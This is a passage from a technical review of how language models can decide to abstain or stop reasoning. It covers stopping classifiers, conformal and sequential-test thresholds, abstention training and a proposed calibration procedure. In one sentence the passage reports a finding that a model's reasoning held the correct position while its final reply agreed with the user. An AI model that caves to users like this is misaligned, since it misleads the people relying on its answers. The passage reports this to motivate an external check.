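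The paper twice describes the effect of *r* the wrong way round, by stating that a lower *r* gives higher selective accuracy. A lower *r* makes the model quit less often, so it finishes more doubtful attempts. In the first example, selective accuracy is 80 percent when *r* is 0.4 and 50 percent when *r* is 0.1. The paper's own formulas also point this way. If the model abstains on a share α of questions and has selective accuracy *S*, its average score is

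$$\alpha r+(1-\alpha)S$$

The proof shows that this is at least *r*, so *S* must also be at least *r*. A developer who wants more reliable answers should therefore normally raise *r*. Doing so also saves computation, but the model will answer fewer questions.

To estimate *V*, Davidov and colleagues let a model finish many problems and marked each final answer right or wrong. They trained a small classifier to predict that mark from the model's internal activity at every token. Similar early states lead to both right and wrong answers, so the classifier learns how often each state ends in success. The researchers set its cut-off to produce a chosen abstention rate, so the classifier only has to rank attempts correctly, and its probabilities need not be calibrated. On new questions from the same source, the abstention rate was within 1.2 percentage points of the target on average.

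The table shows selective accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition mathematics problems. The competing methods decided either from the question alone or after 100 tokens.

| Model | Answering everything | Best competing method, 90% abstention | Dynamic rule, 90% abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43% | 75% | 91% |
| Phi-3-mini | 16% | 34% | 64% |

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3. On 100 problems, Qwen would gain about 6 points with the dynamic rule and none with the best competing method. Phi-3 would lose about 4 points even with the dynamic rule, because it gets only 64 percent of the problems it answers right and needs 75 percent to break even.

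A classifier trained on school mathematics worked almost as well on OlympiadBench as one trained on OlympiadBench. But the method needs access to the model's internal activity, and Davidov and colleagues used only two small models in their mathematics tests. They also did not test the effect of changing the token limit. A classifier trained on attempts of up to 4,000 tokens will probably overestimate the chance of success under a limit of 500, because some of the successes in its training data took more than 500 tokens. The developer would need to retrain or recalibrate it for the new limit.

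### Separate thresholds for answering and giving up

*Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) uses two thresholds to save tokens on questions the model has already solved as well as on hopeless attempts. At each paragraph break in the reasoning, the system forces a provisional answer and measures the model's confidence in it. The model stops and gives that answer if its confidence is above the upper threshold, and gives up if it is below the lower one.

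The lower threshold rises as the model uses more tokens, so the model can continue only if its confidence keeps rising. Similarly, in the coin example with a deadline, a lead that justified another toss early on was too small to justify one near the end.

The developer chooses a tolerable error rate, and the method uses labelled questions to find suitable thresholds. For each possible upper threshold, it calculates the share of questions on which the model would have stopped with a wrong answer. It then adds a safety margin for having only *n* questions,

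$$\text{margin}=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where δ is the accepted probability that the guarantee will fail. Of the thresholds that stay within the tolerated error rate, the method chooses the one that wastes the fewest tokens. It sets the lower threshold in a similar way, by limiting how many right answers the model would miss by giving up.

With δ at 0.05, the margin is 17 percentage points for 50 questions and 4 points for 1,000. A developer who tolerates errors on 20 percent of questions could therefore accept only one error in a set of 50, but 161 in a set of 1,000. With 50 questions, the developer could not meet a tolerance below 17 percent even if the model made no errors.

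Wang and colleagues tested the method with Qwen3-8B on AIME competition problems, using 50 problems to set the thresholds and repeating the test with 40 random splits. The error rate on the remaining problems stayed below the chosen limit when the method included the margin, but exceeded it in many runs when the margin was left out. The lower threshold saved the most tokens when at least half of the questions were too hard for the model, and saved few additional tokens when three quarters were solvable.

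However, the guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, whereas selective accuracy depends only on the questions answered. With a 5 percent limit, if the model answers 50 questions out of 100, at most about 5 answers will be wrong, so selective accuracy is at least about 90 percent. If a smaller budget reduces coverage to 10 questions, the same limit would still allow 5 wrong answers, or half of those given. The guarantee therefore protects users least when the budget is small. An appendix to the paper defines the error rate among answered questions, but the main method does not control it. A developer who wants to keep selective accuracy above 75 percent would have to set the thresholds to limit that rate instead.

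The margin is also valid only for a threshold chosen in advance. If a developer tries hundreds of thresholds, some may pass by luck. Wang and colleagues mention a stricter correction for this but do not use it.

When the researchers set the thresholds on problems with short reasoning and applied them to problems with long reasoning, the lower threshold no longer reliably kept the loss of right answers within its limit. The upper threshold was much more reliable. A developer who changes the reasoning budget should therefore check the rule for giving up with particular care.

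Confidence thresholds don't work well for questions that have no answer, such as the question about the dog's dose that leaves out the dog's weight. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that monitors the wording of the reasoning instead. It checks every 250 tokens how often phrases such as "impossible to determine" have appeared, and stops the model if they are unusually frequent.

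Xie and colleagues set the limit using only answerable questions. With 99 such questions and a tolerance of 5 percent, they record the highest frequency reached in each reasoning trace and take the 95th smallest as the limit. The highest frequency for a new answerable question from the same source is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has at most a 5 percent chance of exceeding the limit.

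This method can therefore account for a model that often expresses doubt on ordinary questions. It doesn't guarantee detecting any particular share of unanswerable questions, and it needs a reasoning trace that the developer can read. Xie and colleagues found the largest gains in mathematics.

### When repeated answers agree

Another approach is to ask a model the same question several times and see whether its answers agree. *CONSOL* (Lee, Qi and colleagues, 2025) applies Wald's sequential probability ratio test to the two most frequent answers. Sampling stops when one is clearly ahead or when there seems to be no clear leader. The table compares this with always drawing 40 samples and choosing the most frequent answer.

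| Test and model | Accuracy with 40 samples | Accuracy with the sequential test | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, o3-mini at low effort | 70.0% | 80.0% | 63.9% |
| AIME 2024, o3-mini at medium effort | 90.0% | 90.0% | 84.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, o3-mini at low effort | 68.2% | 66.7% | 86.2% |
| GSM, GPT-4o-mini | 94.2% | 93.5% | 88.6% |

The gain in the first row comes from only three of 30 problems. The method returns the most frequent answer when it has found no clear leader, so a developer would have to add the option to abstain. This would be worth doing because, when the leading answer made up less than half of o3-mini's samples, neither of the two most frequent answers was likely to be right.

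Prior knowledge about similar questions can reduce the number of samples. Huang, Ma and Zhou (2026), in *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers*, stop once the leading answer has a high enough probability of being the one the model gives most often. With only two possible answers, if the model gives its favourite with probability *p*, the required lead is

$$\frac{\ln\bigl((1-\delta)/\delta\bigr)}{\ln\bigl(p/(1-p)\bigr)}$$

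rounded up, where 1 − δ is the required probability. For 90 percent, a model that gives its favourite answer 60 percent of the time needs a lead of six, as with a lightly biased coin. If it gives its favourite 90 percent of the time, a single sample is enough. With more possible answers, Huang and colleagues prove that it is enough to track the two leading counts and the total for all the others when the required probability is very high. The rule may stop too soon if the new questions are harder than those used to estimate *p*.

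*CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) provides a guarantee that holds whenever sampling stops. You first name an answer, say Saturday, and the method tests whether the model gives it more often than any other. Suppose you start with 1 unit of money and, before each sample, bet half your money on Saturday against Sunday. Each Saturday multiplies your money by 1.5, each Sunday halves it, and any other answer leaves it unchanged. If Saturday is no more common than Sunday, you can't expect to make a profit, and the chance of ever reaching 60 units is at most 1 in 60. Twenty Saturdays and five Sundays would give you about 104 units.

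CITE combines bets of several sizes and checks that no common answer is still unseen. Together, these steps keep the chance of a false certificate below a chosen level, such as 5 percent, even if you look at the results after every sample. A deadline or an impatient user can therefore end sampling early without weakening a certificate already issued. If no certificate has been issued by then, the system can abstain.

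Qwen3-30B needed about 12 samples on average on a set of emergency-room decisions, where its answers were very consistent, but CITE needed about 234 in a simulation with answers spread more like those of a typical language model. You also have to choose which answer to test before sampling begins. Ota and colleagues leave the case where the samples determine that choice for future work. CONSOL chooses its leading answer from the samples, which biases the test toward that answer, so the usual guarantee of Wald's test doesn't carry over directly.

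None of these tests shows that the answer is correct, as Ota and colleagues stress about their own test. Suppose a model answers "Sunday" 80 percent of the time because it keeps making the same calendar mistake. More samples will only make it clearer that Sunday is its most common answer. The samples are drawn independently, but they share the model's mistakes. If the prompt contains a user's false claim, that claim may influence every sample too.

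A developer therefore has to use labelled questions to measure how often answers with a given level of agreement are correct, and compare that rate with the answering threshold.

### Training a model to abstain or applying a threshold outside it

All these methods make the decision outside the model. Developers can also train a model to abstain, which sounds more natural, because the model could learn how to answer and when to abstain together. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, compared the two approaches at equal coverage. They point out that training can reduce errors either by correcting answers or by withholding those that would have been wrong:

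$$\text{errors after}=\text{errors before}-\text{net answers corrected}-\text{wrong answers withheld}$$

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and a threshold withholds 30 answers, 24 of them wrong. Of the remaining 70 answers, 16 are wrong, or 23 percent. If training also corrects a net 7 of those 70 answers, the error rate falls to 13 percent, although the system is no better at choosing which questions to decline.

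Zhang and colleagues found this pattern in TruthRL, a training method that rewards right answers with 1, abstentions with 0 and wrong answers with −1. Averaged over three models and three sets of factual questions, 84.3 percent of the questions the trained models declined were ones the original models had got wrong. An external threshold based on whether repeated answers had the same meaning did just as well, at 84.6 percent, while one based on simple token probabilities reached only 59.5 percent. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers.

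The researchers then trained models for accuracy alone and used an external threshold to decide when to abstain, based on a classifier applied to the model's internal activity. At equal coverage, the average error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than with TruthRL, and 8.1 and 9.4 points lower than with two other methods of abstention training. The external threshold did better than TruthRL in only 17 of 27 comparisons. Accuracy training often weakened the models' own confidence signals, but refitting the classifier after training largely restored its ability to detect wrong answers.

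In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared the approaches in Qwen3-14B. They trained a separate copy of the model to judge whether a proposed answer was right, using 8,000 answers to 2,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, and calibrated its judgments on another 500 questions. With a threshold *t*, a right answer scores 1 − *t*, a wrong answer scores −*t* and an abstention scores 0. The results below combine thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85.

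| Method | TriviaQA: coverage | Selective accuracy | Score | NQ-Open: coverage | Selective accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in the prompt | 79% | 57% | −0.141 | 57% | 26% | −0.279 |
| Best version trained to abstain | 28% | 78% | +0.009 | 10% | 52% | −0.023 |
| External threshold, model's own confidence | 20% | 77% | +0.024 | 11% | 36% | −0.031 |
| External threshold, trained judge | 31% | 86% | +0.043 | 10% | 57% | −0.012 |

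The trained judge did best on TriviaQA, and it was easier to control than the model trained to abstain. Raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced the share of questions the judge answered from about 41 to 21 percent, but reduced the other model's share by only 2 percentage points. Moon's small models had also responded poorly to a threshold stated in the prompt.

Terven and colleagues identify a possible reason. Their training method compares the reward for each reply with the average reward for the other replies to the same question. If every reply is an answer, changing *t* shifts all the rewards equally, so the differences between them stay the same. The model can learn about the threshold only from questions that receive both answers and abstentions. But the training used only 504 questions, and the results varied between runs, so more training might still produce better results.

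On NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into a search engine, every method scored below zero, the score for abstaining on every question. The judge was calibrated on TriviaQA, and that calibration did not transfer well enough to NQ-Open. Automatic grading also lowered the scores by rejecting some valid answers. After the researchers corrected a sample of the grades, the judge scored −0.004, too close to zero to distinguish it from always abstaining.

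The evidence so far favours training a model to answer well and using a separate threshold, outside the model, to decide whether to show the answer. This should be especially useful under pressure, because a developer can inspect or change the threshold without retraining the model. However, both studies used short factual questions without deadlines or insistent users.

### A proposed procedure

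The proposed procedure below combines these methods with the rules derived earlier for budgets and user messages. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Fix the payoffs for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions before looking at any results, and calculate the answering threshold from them with Chow's rule. Terven and colleagues fixed their thresholds in advance in this way, but they chose them for an experiment and did not derive them from harm to real users.

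2. Calibrate confidence separately at each reasoning budget. Run labelled questions at that budget, force an answer to each, and find out how often answers with a given raw confidence are right. Repeat this after any further training. Researchers have tested calibration on labelled questions, but not a full set of calibrations for one model across shrinking budgets.

3. Keep the answering threshold the same when the budget falls, and let coverage fall with it. Jurayj and colleagues and Nogueira and colleagues applied fixed thresholds at many budgets, but to raw token probabilities, which rose too high during long reasoning.

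4. Let a user's message change the decision only if it adds evidence or changes the payoffs. Measure confidence in a fresh conversation that leaves out the user's demands and the model's earlier answers but keeps any argument, along with any sign that the user has relevant expertise. Moon measured confidence in fresh conversations without user pressure. No one has tested whether this protects a system from pushback or insistence.

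5. Measure coverage and selective accuracy under each kind of pressure, using the same labelled questions. Developers can already take both measurements, but the experiments on user pressure described earlier rarely included them.

This invented example shows how the second and third steps work together. It keeps the payoffs of 1 and −3, so the threshold is still 75 percent.

| Token budget | Raw confidence at which answers are 75% likely to be right | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Average score |
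|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.82 | 20% | 84% | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 45% | 87% | 0.22 |
| 4,000 | 0.97 | 70% | 90% | 0.42 |

The cut-off on raw confidence changes with the budget, but it still corresponds to a 75 percent chance of being right. A developer who kept the cut-off at 0.97 for all three budgets would withhold too many answers at 250 tokens.

The fourth step also requires a check on the final reply. *SPINE* showed that in long conversations, a model's reasoning can contain the right position while its reply agrees with the user. The external system should therefore compare the reply with the answer it has approved, and block or replace the reply if they differ.

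Finally, the developer can compare the results with the earlier predictions for smaller budgets and bare demands. If coverage rises and selective accuracy falls after a demand such as "Just tell me!", the developer can use the confidence measurements to check whether the system has lowered its threshold for answering or become overconfident.

These checks need a fair number of answers. With 100 answers and a selective accuracy of 80 percent, the standard error is 4 percentage points, so the developer can't tell whether true accuracy is above 75 percent. With about 256 answers, the standard error falls to 2.5 points. If coverage is only 20 percent, getting that many answers takes about 1,280 questions for each kind of pressure.

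### Cost, shifting data and too much caution

The procedure could use up the computation it is supposed to save. Interrupting a model to get a provisional answer takes extra tokens, and repeated sampling takes many more. CONSOL saved up to 89 percent of the tokens needed for 40 samples, but it still used roughly as many tokens as 5 to 14 single answers. When the budget is tight, a classifier applied to one attempt is usually more practical.

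A simple rule may also be good enough. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) compared learned stopping rules with a fixed token budget for every question in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*. With each method allowed to spoil at most 5 percent of the questions, the fixed budget saved an average of 20.5 percent of tokens across 15 combinations of model and task, and the learned rule saved 22.7 percent. Neither was better on every task. These systems always answered, so the study does not show which method is better for abstention. But a developer could start with one fixed budget and a single confidence check at the end, and add more frequent checks only if they save enough.

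A more serious objection is that the guarantees depend on new questions resembling the labelled ones. Dong and colleagues calibrated stopping rules on one task and used them on another. In 18 of 44 pairs of tasks, the rules spoiled the answers to more than the permitted 5 percent of questions. Recalibrating on the new task brought that share back under the limit in every pair. Dong and colleagues recommend periodically running a labelled sample of real requests with both shortened and full reasoning, and recalibrating when the share of spoiled answers exceeds the limit or the requests change. A service that abstains should check selective accuracy on the same sample.

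User pressure can itself shift the data, so calibration on polite, single questions may not apply to a conversation in which the user has objected four times. Measuring confidence in a fresh conversation should make the two cases more alike. If the developer has to include the conversation when measuring confidence, the labelled examples should also include pushback from users who are sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Otherwise the system could learn to treat all objections as wrong or all as right.

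The procedure could also make a model abstain too often. At 90 percent abstention, Qwen gave about 9 right answers per 100 OlympiadBench problems, compared with 43 if it had answered everything. Withholding the other 34 makes sense only if wrong answers do enough harm. Developers can check for excess caution by measuring how often the system's withheld answers to labelled questions are right. If the threshold is 75 percent and answers just below the cut-off are right 85 percent of the time, the cut-off is too high. If those answers are right only 60 percent of the time, the payoffs justify withholding them, and users who want them need hedged answers or a lower threshold.
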